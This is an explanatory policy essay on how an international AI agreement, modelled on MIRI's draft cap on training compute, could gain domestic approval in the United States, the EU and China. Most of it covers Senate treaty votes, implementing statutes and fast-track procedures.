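# Domestic approval routes for an international AI agreement: speed, durability and reversal in the United States, the European Union and China

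## What domestic approval does, and why its timing matters for an AI agreement

Domestic approval is the step in treaty-making at which a country's institutions authorise it to take on an international obligation. It comes after diplomats have settled the text and before the country formally commits to it. In the United States the president can seek the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, ask both houses of Congress for an ordinary statute, or in some cases act alone. In the European Union the Council, made up of member states' ministers, concludes agreements, usually with the European Parliament's consent. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC) decides on important treaties, and the State Council, the cabinet, approves many of the others.

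The choice among these routes affects how soon an agreement on artificial intelligence binds a country, how long the commitment tends to last and how easily the next government can end it. Timing matters because the technology changes much faster than most parliaments vote.

### From a negotiated text to a binding obligation

Once diplomats have a text, their governments sign it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty on how states make, keep and end treaties, allows signature alone to bind a state where the text provides for that or the negotiators intended it. For weightier agreements, signature usually records only that the government accepts the wording and means to seek approval at home. (The Convention has an approval history of its own. China joined in 1997. The United States signed in 1970 and the Senate has never consented, though American officials accept many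 of its rules as customary law, meaning law that binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as binding. The EU is not a state and could not join; its courts apply the customary rules.)

Signing a treaty still has a legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is narrow but can last for decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but thirty years later neither has ratified it and it is still not in force. If a treaty capped AI training, Article 18 might rule out rushing through one enormous training run before the cap took effect, but it probably would not require a company to register its chips.

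Domestic approval comes next, followed by ratification, the formal act by which a state tells the other parties that it consents to be bound. In the United States, the Senate consents to a treaty, and the president then decides whether to ratify it. Newspapers often treat approval and ratification as the same step.

An agreement enters into force when it becomes legally binding on those that have consented to it, and its text sets the condition for this. A two-party agreement usually enters into force once both sides have notified each other that their domestic approval is complete, so the slower approval determines the date. Agreements among many states often require a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which required 65, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

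Even after approval, many agreements need implementing legislation, domestic law that makes companies and officials do what the agreement requires. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention four days before it entered into force, but Congress did not pass the statute that opened American chemical plants to international inspectors until October 1998. For about eighteen months, the United States lacked the legal means to provide the inspections it had promised its partners.

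Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits provisional application, which lets governments apply all or part of a signed agreement before it formally enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war agreement on world trade, never formally entered into force. Its members applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The EU also often applies its agreements provisionally while national parliaments deliberate. A state can normally stop provisional application by telling its partners that it does not intend to join. Until then, its government still needs authority under its own law for whatever it does.

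### The same obligation by every route

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an agreement's domestic label does not affect whether it is a treaty. American lawyers distinguish a Senate treaty from a congressional-executive agreement, which rests on an ordinary statute, and from a sole executive agreement, which the president makes on constitutional authority alone, but for China or any other partner all three are treaties. The definition excludes non-binding instruments, which are written political commitments that create no obligation under international law. US law requires the executive to report some of these to Congress as well.

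Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If Congress refuses to pay for inspections that the United States has promised, the United States is in breach and cannot use the separation of powers as a defence.

Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can escape a treaty on the ground that its consent broke its own law on treaty-making, but only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Nigeria made a similar argument about a declaration on its maritime boundary with Cameroon, which its head of state had signed in 1975. It claimed that the declaration was invalid because its Supreme Military Council had never approved it. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002 because heads of state can ordinarily commit their countries and Cameroon had no general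 duty to keep itself informed about Nigeria's constitutional law.

So a president who takes a disputed shortcut to domestic approval will probably still have committed the country abroad. This gives China only limited reassurance, because international law cannot guarantee that the next American president will stay in the agreement or that Congress will pass the statutes needed to carry it out. To judge whether an agreement is likely to last and be carried out, Chinese and American negotiators would each have to study the other country's approval route.

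### What governments would have to approve

How much the approval route matters depends on what the agreement requires. Officials alone can keep a promise to answer the telephone in a crisis, but a promise that no company will train a model above a certain size must be backed by law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, has drafted a US–China agreement that shows what the second sort of promise might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the draft, which aims to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until this can be done safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The draft can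 be useful even to readers who doubt the extinction risk, because it is specific enough to show whose behaviour would have to change.

The main limits are on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and training above 10^24 would be prohibited. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a lower ceiling, 10^23, for post-training, the further training of an existing model. These limits are low enough that no one could repeat the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

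Most of the resulting duties land on private parties:

- A developer planning a run in the monitored band would have to report its code, its data and its estimated compute to a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the body could pause it.
- Anyone owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the facility would have to shut.
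- Chip factories would operate under monitoring or close, and sales of advanced chips would need the body's approval.
- Researchers would have to give up some lines of work altogether, including training methods that would sharply reduce the compute a general-purpose system needs.

Each signatory would also have to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions.

Some of the draft's duties bind only governments. They would sit on an Executive Council that decides by unanimity, answer inquiries about suspected violations within five days, and monitor each other with their own intelligence services. A US president could do much of that with existing powers. Existing US law less clearly covers the duties on private companies. Export controls already reach the sale of advanced chips abroad, but no US statute plainly allows the government to forbid a company to train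 a large model at home, or gives a Chinese inspector the right to enter its data centre. The EU is somewhat closer, because its AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models whose developers owe extra duties, though it does not prohibit models for exceeding that threshold.

Under the draft, the technical body could revise the compute thresholds, subject to a veto by either power on the Executive Council, and its director-general could change them in an emergency for up to thirty days. Legislators would therefore be approving a procedure for changing the thresholds as well as the initial numbers. If a national statute fixed the ceiling at 10^24 and the body then lowered it to 10^23, companies would continue to follow the statute, and their government would be in breach of the agreement until its legislature amended the statute.

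### Speed, durability and reversibility

The routes can be compared on three measures. *Speed* is the time from signature until the agreement binds, or until provisional application begins if the parties use it. Where companies must act, the date implementing legislation takes effect matters just as much. *Durability* is how long a commitment stays in force and is kept. A commitment can be in force without being kept, for example when a government stays in the agreement but underfunds the agency that enforces it. *Reversibility* is how easily a later government can lawfully end the commitment or the domestic law that carries it out.

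A commitment that is easy to reverse can still be durable. Reversibility is how easily the law allows a commitment to be undone, which can be determined on the first day, whereas durability is how long the commitment actually lasts. Members applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally could stop on sixty days' notice, yet the arrangement lasted 47 years because most of them continued to find it worthwhile.

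A government can reverse its commitment by leaving the agreement, or its legislature can do so by repealing the domestic law that carries the agreement out. Either can happen without the other. The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020 but kept much EU-derived law in force through its own statute. The MIRI draft would require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and cooperate during that year while the other parties made sure that it did not retain the capacity to build superintelligence. A legislature that repealed the licensing law for training runs could free its companies much sooner. The state would still be a party, and in breach, but the training runs would be under way. Withdrawal by an American president would worry partners less, because any statute would stand until Congress repealed it, though a president can also enforce a statute weakly.

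An AI agreement of the type MIRI proposes would make unusually hard demands on domestic approval, because Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin soon and think it might have to last decades. If a route produces a signature and an obligation within weeks, the agreement may not survive the next election. Enlisting legislators gives more people a stake in defending the agreement, but it may take too long.

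### What a year's delay means

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued, it would more than triple during a one-year wait for approval, and grow more than a hundredfold in the four years and three months that the Chemical Weapons Convention took from signature to entry into force. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but even at half the pace, the length would grow more than tenfold over the same period.

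A cap on compute also becomes less effective while legislators debate it, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data that get more out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling when their agreement took effect would be more capable, potentially much more, than one trained at that scale when they wrote. They also warn that delay makes AI chips more likely to spread, and the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, on which monitoring depends, more likely to loosen. The number of large models grows too. According to MIRI, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling, and by 2025 there were about 30 such models.

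They are most concerned about AI that automates AI research, after which progress could far outpace any treaty process. The median forecasts they cite from independent experts, made by 2025, for when this will happen range from 2028 to 2033. An agreement signed at the end of 2026 would enter into force in early 2031 if it took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

Approval at different speeds can put the faster country at a disadvantage. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States began observing the cap at signature and China took a year to approve the agreement, the United States could, on that estimate, lose its entire lead before China was bound by the agreement. Both sides therefore have reason to want their obligations to start on the same day and to want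 the other to avoid a slow approval route.

### Where US–China diplomacy stands

Nothing the United States and China have announced on AI appears to need legislative approval. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After President Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

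The White House issued its own fact sheet and called the body the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two separate lists, with different names for the same body and no stated duty beyond talking, look much more like non-binding instruments than a treaty under Article 2.

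They still have some value. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. But it quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. The staged path that MIRI sketches towards its own agreement includes such communication channels at the second stage. In the first stage, both countries track AI chips and research at home and agree to limited transparency, and neither list includes that.

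Expectations rose a little before Trump and Xi met again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the incident channel before the September summit, described a dialogue in which the two sides would share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The account also says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no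 specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

One substantive understanding did emerge, and the public learned of it when Bessent told CNBC in a television interview on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

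Trump says he objects to global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Read literally, that leaves room for a bilateral deal with Beijing, of which the military understanding is a small example. It leaves much less room for anything like the MIRI draft, which most other countries would eventually have to join.

On 23 September Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on standards for developing, testing and using frontier AI models. Their letter, which the committee's Democrats published in *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, also calls for technological verification of whatever terms the two sides accept. This puts 17 senators on record for an agreement of some kind, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate when all 100 members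 are present.

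## Approval by two-thirds of the US Senate

The process starts when the president sends the treaty to the Senate. Those 67 votes come near the end, and the president then ratifies the treaty.

### From the White House to the Senate and back

The State Department first decides whether an agreement will go to the Senate as a treaty, partly on the basis of past practice. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* lists arms control among the subjects on which presidents have generally sought Senate approval. A cap on AI training verified by foreign inspectors looks much like arms control, so senators would probably expect a vote.

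The president then sends the text to the Senate with a letter explaining it. There is no deadline for doing so. The United States signed the World Health Organization's tobacco-control convention more than twenty years ago, and no president has sent it to the Senate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains the Senate rules that govern the next steps. The treaty goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can report it to the full Senate, with or without a favourable recommendation, or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty remains pending when a Congress, the two-year term between elections, ends. But if the committee has reported the treaty and the full Senate has not finished with it by then, it returns to the committee, which has to report it again. A treaty that President Trump sent to the Senate this month would still be pending in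 January, before a committee with a new Democratic majority.

Once the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader decides when to bring it to the floor. Senators can amend the text itself, though they often agree to skip that stage. They then take up a resolution of ratification, the document in which the Senate gives its advice and consent, and can attach several kinds of terms to it:

- A reservation changes or limits what the United States takes on.
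- An understanding records how the United States reads a provision.
- A declaration states a policy or settles a point of domestic law.
- A condition tells the president to do something, often before ratifying.

The Senate can change a treaty's terms by simple majority. Only the final vote on the resolution, or a motion to postpone the treaty indefinitely, requires two-thirds. Senators in the majority can therefore change a treaty even if they lack the votes to approve it, and a partner such as China could refuse the new terms.

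After the Senate consents, the president can ratify the treaty, wait or drop it. William Howard Taft dropped two arbitration treaties with Britain and France in 1912 because he disliked what senators had added to them.

### Counting to two-thirds

Republicans hold 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus 47, as they did before the November elections (Stanton and Bickerton, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, 2026). If every Republican voted for a treaty today, it would need 14 votes from the Democratic caucus. When the new Congress begins in January 2027, the Democratic caucus will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44 (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). The 56 include two senators who only caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). A treaty backed by the whole Democratic caucus would then need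 11 Republican votes, and one backed by every Republican would need 23 votes from the Democratic caucus.

Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's special election, explained in *Answering your questions* (Brown, 2026) that he could take office from 15 December if the Senate is still sitting. The Senate would then be split 52 to 48 for the last days of the old Congress. Either party could still block a treaty, because 34 votes against are enough when all 100 senators vote.

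Treaties have not always won the support of 11 Republicans. Thirteen voted for New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, in December 2010. Only eight voted for the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2012, and it lost by 61 to 38, five votes short. Taylor (2019), in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, attributes the defeat to outside groups, above all a homeschooling association, which wrongly argued that the treaty would interfere with teaching children at home. Taylor joined the committee's staff soon afterwards and worked on a second attempt. To answer the critics, the staff drafted a resolution with three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations. The homeschooling objection went away, but others replaced it, and the treaty still lacked the votes. An AI treaty would probably face better-funded opponents.

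Senate approval may be easier because the president is a Republican. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) compared two pairs of arms-control treaties and found that the Republican president in each pair had no trouble with the Senate, while the Democrat had to offer substantial concessions to the senators whose endorsement mattered. Jimmy Carter nearly won approval of the SALT II treaty by offering higher defence spending, but a run of crises with the Soviet Union then made the concessions he would have needed too great. Two pairs are limited evidence, but they fit the common view that voters trust a hawk who makes a deal with a rival. A cap negotiated by Trump would probably need fewer concessions to win Republican votes than the same cap negotiated by a Democrat.

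Attendance also matters a little, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present. On 3 December 2026, 87 senators voted on a motion about a batch of nominations, according to Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). With that attendance, a treaty would need 58 votes. But opponents who expected to lose on such a day could refuse to end debate, and ending debate on a treaty takes 60 votes regardless of attendance.

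### How long approval has taken

The table lists the four treaties that best show the range, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, like an AI treaty, opens private companies to foreign inspectors.

| Treaty | Signed | Sent to the Senate | Senate vote | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | January 1988 | 93–5, May 1988 | June 1988 |
| New START | April 2010 | May 2010 | 71–26, December 2010 | February 2011 |
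| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | November 1993 | 74–26, April 1997 | April 1997 |
| US–Chile tax treaty | February 2010 | May 2012 | 95–2, June 2023 | December 2023 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | September 1997 | 48–51, October 1999 | Not in force |

The INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, is close to the best case for how quickly a major treaty can take effect. Ronald Reagan wanted to exchange the ratification documents with Mikhail Gorbachev at a summit in Moscow, and the Senate voted two days before it opened. The treaty still took almost six months from signature to entry into force, about as long as Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States alone paused AI development.

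New START took ten months, and Barack Obama won Senate approval by agreeing to a major nuclear modernisation programme. The Senate voted twelve days before that Congress ended. If it had not voted by then, the treaty would have gone back to the committee and then to a Senate with more Republicans.

Hardly anyone opposed the Chilean tax treaty, but it met a different obstacle. The Senate usually passes uncontroversial treaties by unanimous consent to save floor time, and *The Death of Article II Treaties?* (Hathaway and colleagues, 2018) points out that this lets a single senator block a treaty. Senator Rand Paul blocked tax treaties this way for years, objecting that they threatened Americans' financial privacy. By the time Senate leaders held a vote on the Chilean treaty, Congress had rewritten American tax law, so the Senate added two reservations, which Chile also had to approve.

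The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty even though many senators had tried to avoid that outcome. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had held the treaty there for two years. When Democrats demanded action, the Republican leadership suddenly offered them a vote within days, and they accepted without having the two-thirds majority they needed. Sixty-two senators then signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent and a few opponents refused. The treaty has remained with the committee ever since.

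Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, studied multilateral treaties from 1967 onwards. On average, presidents took about two years to send a treaty to the Senate, and ratification took about two more. A quarter of the treaties the United States signed never completed this process. The quick exceptions mostly concern NATO. The United States signed the protocols admitting several new members in March 2003, and the Senate consented in May. In 2022 the Senate approved the admission of Finland and Sweden within a month of signature. Those treaties had broad support and placed no obligations on American companies.

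Kelley and Pevehouse think the delays arise partly because Senate floor time is scarce, and time spent on a treaty can't be used for domestic bills that voters will notice. In their data, presidents with more support in Congress were less likely to send treaties to the Senate, presumably because they had better uses for the time. By that reasoning, Trump may find a treaty more attractive after January, when Democrats control both houses and his domestic bills have little chance of passing. But the Democratic majority leader will control the Senate floor and would also have to want the treaty.

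Presidents have mostly stopped submitting treaties to the Senate. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) counts about 23 submitted a year under Bill Clinton, 12 under George W. Bush and five under Obama. Trump submitted five in total in the first three and a half years of his first term. John Kerry, a former chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the House in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

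Approvals have fallen as well. The Senate approved just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999, according to Hathaway and colleagues, but a total of 18 from 2013 to 2018, according to Taylor. Seventeen went through unanimously, on subjects such as extradition, fisheries and maritime boundaries, and committee staff worked to keep outside groups from noticing them. The other, which admitted Montenegro to NATO, was the only one to get a floor vote. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page, which is not a complete list, shows no approval after that of the Chilean treaty. The only treaty on the page from the present Congress, on legal assistance with the United Arab Emirates, reached the Senate in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency.

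Senate approval of an AI treaty would require a long public campaign, concessions to sceptics and a recorded vote, as it did for New START in 2010. The Senate has not approved an arms-control treaty this way since then.

### What the president gets for the trouble

Under Article VI of the Constitution, treaties are part of the supreme law of the land, alongside federal statutes. If a state tried to attract AI developers by permitting training runs above an agreed cap, a federal court could strike down the permission, provided the treaty had force in domestic law. This protection is useful, but an ordinary act of Congress overrides state law just as well.

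The more distinctive benefit of Senate approval is evidence of support from both parties. Neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so every treaty approved since then has had votes from both. A Chinese negotiator could take a vote of 70 or more as a sign that whichever party won the next presidential election had already accepted the deal. The vote would not guarantee that the United States stayed in, because presidents have withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties without asking the Senate, as Trump did from the INF Treaty in 2019.

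The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains that senators can shape how a treaty operates by attaching conditions to their consent. Such conditions can hold a president to a bargain. Before the INF vote, the Reagan administration had tried to reinterpret an older missile defence treaty so that it could test space weapons. The Senate responded with a condition that the United States would interpret the INF Treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate consented. As a condition of approving New START, the Senate required President Obama to certify that he intended to modernise or replace the bombers, submarines and missiles that carry nuclear weapons.

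Some conditions also make a treaty harder to verify. The Senate attached 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention, including one that forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Senators might well demand that no inspector take model weights or training code out of the country. They would also have to decide whether to consent in advance to the international technical body's revisions of the compute thresholds in the MIRI draft, or to insist on approving each revision. If they insisted on approving each one, a change meant to take weeks would need another two-thirds vote.

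### Why both houses would still have to vote

American courts can apply a *self-executing* treaty as domestic law once it is in force. A *non-self-executing* treaty binds the United States under international law, but American courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes implementing legislation. The Supreme Court clearly distinguished the two in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

A treaty approved by the Senate may still need a statute before US courts can enforce it, as the case of José Ernesto Medellín showed. Texas had sentenced Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty on consular relations required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused.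 The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international duty to obey the ruling, since it had promised in the UN Charter to do so. But it read that promise ("undertakes to comply") as a commitment by the government to act in future, which judges could not enforce directly. It also held that the president could not turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law alone. Congress could have done so by statute but had not. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of its duty to obey the ruling.

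An AI treaty would probably not be self-executing either, because most of its clauses would require governments to act, for example by licensing training runs, registering chips and admitting inspectors. The Senate would likely remove any doubt by declaring this explicitly, as it often does.

Carrying out parts of the treaty would require a statute, however the treaty is worded. The Constitution allows the government to spend money only under an appropriation made by law, so the House must agree before the government can pay inspectors or open an enforcement agency. Lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. Inspectors who want to enter a private data centre against its owner's wishes need a legal procedure that satisfies the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Congress created such a procedure for chemical plants, including warrants, in the Chemical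 Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

American courts might not enforce later changes to the agreement's movable thresholds. In 2006 a federal appeals court heard a case about the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Its parties meet regularly to decide how much of certain chemicals each country may use, and an environmental group argued that one of these decisions bound the US Environmental Protection Agency. The court held that the decision was not law that American judges could enforce, partly because letting an international body make such law might be unconstitutional. If an AI body lowered the compute cap, an American company could argue on the same grounds that the new cap did not bind it. To prevent that, Congress would have to provide for such changes in the statute, for instance by ordering a US agency to issue a matching rule within a set number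 of days.

Congress can pass such a law before the Senate consents to the treaty. It ordered a phase-down of the refrigerants known as HFCs in December 2020, and the Senate consented to the matching treaty, the Kigali Amendment, by 69 to 27 in September 2022. American companies already had to follow the domestic rules by then, which may have made the treaty easier to support.

The implementing statute is also easier to pass than the treaty. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. From January, a united Democratic caucus would need four Republican senators to pass the statute and 11 to approve the treaty.

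## Approval by an ordinary act of the US Congress

Congress can approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, and the result is called a congressional-executive agreement. The United States joined the World Trade Organization and made all 16 of its comprehensive free trade agreements this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

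### Before the talks or after them

Congress can authorise an agreement before the president negotiates it. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let presidents sign agreements that cut tariffs within set limits, and put the cuts into effect by proclamation without another vote. This worked while trade talks were mainly about tariff rates, but by the 1960s negotiators were also bargaining over safety standards and government purchasing. Changing those rules often meant changing statutes, and Congress wanted to see the changes before approving them. Congress now votes on such agreements after they are negotiated, through a bill that approves the text and amends US law to match.

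Authorisation in advance is the faster method, because the agreement can bind the country as soon as the president signs it. Congress could, for example, let the president agree with China on any training cap between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, provided that both sides could verify it. But members would hand over a great deal of power before knowing what China had offered in return. They would also have to word the grant precisely. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs that President Trump had based on an emergency-powers statute, because the statute did not authorise them.

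Under a compromise Congress adopted for civil nuclear technology, the president can sign an agreement to share it with another country. A standard agreement takes effect after a review period unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The United States and China signed one in 1985. Congress let it take effect that December, but barred nuclear exports under it until the president certified that China had given adequate assurances about the spread of nuclear weapons. No president did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998, so American companies could not sell reactors under the agreement for its first twelve years.

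### Counting the votes

An ordinary bill needs a House majority and usually 60 senators to end debate. A statute can set an expedited procedure, which limits debate in advance and so removes the need for 60 votes. The table shows what each method would require from January 2027, if every senator voted.

| Method | House | Senate | Republican senators a united Democratic caucus would need | Democratic caucus votes united Republicans would need |
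|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | No vote | 67 | 11 | 23 |
| Ordinary bill | Majority | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 4 | 16 |
| Bill with an expedited procedure | Majority | Majority | 0 | 6, with the vice-president breaking the tie |

The UN disabilities convention failed in the Senate in 2012 with 61 votes, short of the two-thirds needed for a treaty but enough to end debate on a bill, which takes 60. Approval by bill would also have required a majority in the House, which Republicans controlled.

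Getting a bill to the floor can be harder than winning the vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will have to start again.

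### How fast track works

Since 1974, Congress has offered presidents trade promotion authority, often called fast track, for limited periods. The president pursues goals that Congress has written into law and consults members during negotiations. In return, Congress promises to vote on the finished agreement by a deadline, without amendments. This gives trading partners some assurance that they will not have to negotiate a second time with Congress.

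The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019) sets out the procedure under the most recent version, which Congress passed in 2015. President Trump used it for the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA):

1. Congress writes its negotiating objectives into the statute. In 2015 these ranged from farm trade to labour rights.
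2. The president gives Congress written notice at least 90 days before talks begin. The Trump administration did so in May 2017, and the talks ran from August 2017 to September 2018.
3. The president gives another 90 days' notice before signing and publishes the text 60 days before. The three leaders signed the USMCA on 30 November 2018.
4. The president tells Congress which laws would have to change, and the US International Trade Commission reports on the economic effects. A government shutdown delayed the USMCA report until April 2019.
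5. At least 30 days before submitting a bill, the president sends Congress the final text and a draft statement of how agencies will carry it out. The Trump administration did this on 30 May 2019.
6. The president submits the bill. Committees cannot amend it, and if they have not reported it after 45 session days it can go to the floor without them.
7. Each house debates the bill for at most 20 hours and then votes on it, without amendments and by simple majority.

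Congress moved quickly after the administration submitted the USMCA bill on 13 December 2019. The House passed it six days later by 385 to 41, the day after impeaching Trump. The Senate followed on 16 January by 89 to 10, and Trump signed it on 29 January, as the Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA and the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA)* (2020) records. The bill became law 47 days after submission. But the agreement entered into force on 1 July 2020, 19 months after it was signed, which was nearly twice as long as New START took.

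Fast track limits how long Congress can consider a bill but sets no deadline for submitting it, so most of the delay came before submission. Democrats had won the House in November 2018 and wanted changes. Trump's trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, negotiated with working groups chosen by Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and the three countries signed a protocol amending the agreement three days before the bill was submitted, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020). Mexico's Senate had ratified the original text in June and had to vote again. Congress could not amend the bill under fast track, but it still changed the agreement by bargaining before the bill was submitted.

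The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) notes that Congress has ultimately approved every agreement presidents submitted under fast track. This record overstates how readily Congress approves agreements, because presidents hold back those they expect it to reject. Barack Obama signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016 but never submitted it for approval, and Trump withdrew the American signature a year later.

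Either house can also suspend the fast-track deadlines, because they are rules of the House and Senate. When George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia in April 2008 without House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's consent, the House voted within days to suspend the deadlines for that agreement. Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011.

The 2015 authority expired in July 2021, and Congress has not renewed it. LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, blames presidents of both parties for making trade policy without it, noting that Trump used it once and Joe Biden never did. A president negotiating an AI agreement today would have no expedited procedure, and the expired trade authority would not have covered a cap on training runs anyway.

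### A fast track for an AI agreement

Congress could create a fast-track procedure for AI agreements. The enabling statute would have to pass by the ordinary route, so supporters would still need 60 senators once, but they could seek those votes during the negotiations. In 2015 Congress took about ten weeks to pass fast track for trade agreements, with final votes of 218 to 206 in the House and 60 to 38 in the Senate.

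The timetable for trade agreements would be too slow for an AI agreement. An AI statute could require 15 days' notice before signing, then give committees 10 session days and each house another five to vote. If both houses worked at the same time, they could finish about a month after receiving the bill. The statute could also set a deadline for submitting the bill to Congress, to avoid a delay like the year between the USMCA's signing and the submission of its bill.

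Congress could use its 1934 method for the compute thresholds and let the Commerce Department adopt the international technical body's changes by regulation, within a stated range. A permitted change, such as lowering a threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, would bind American companies within weeks. A change outside the range would go back to Congress for an expedited vote.

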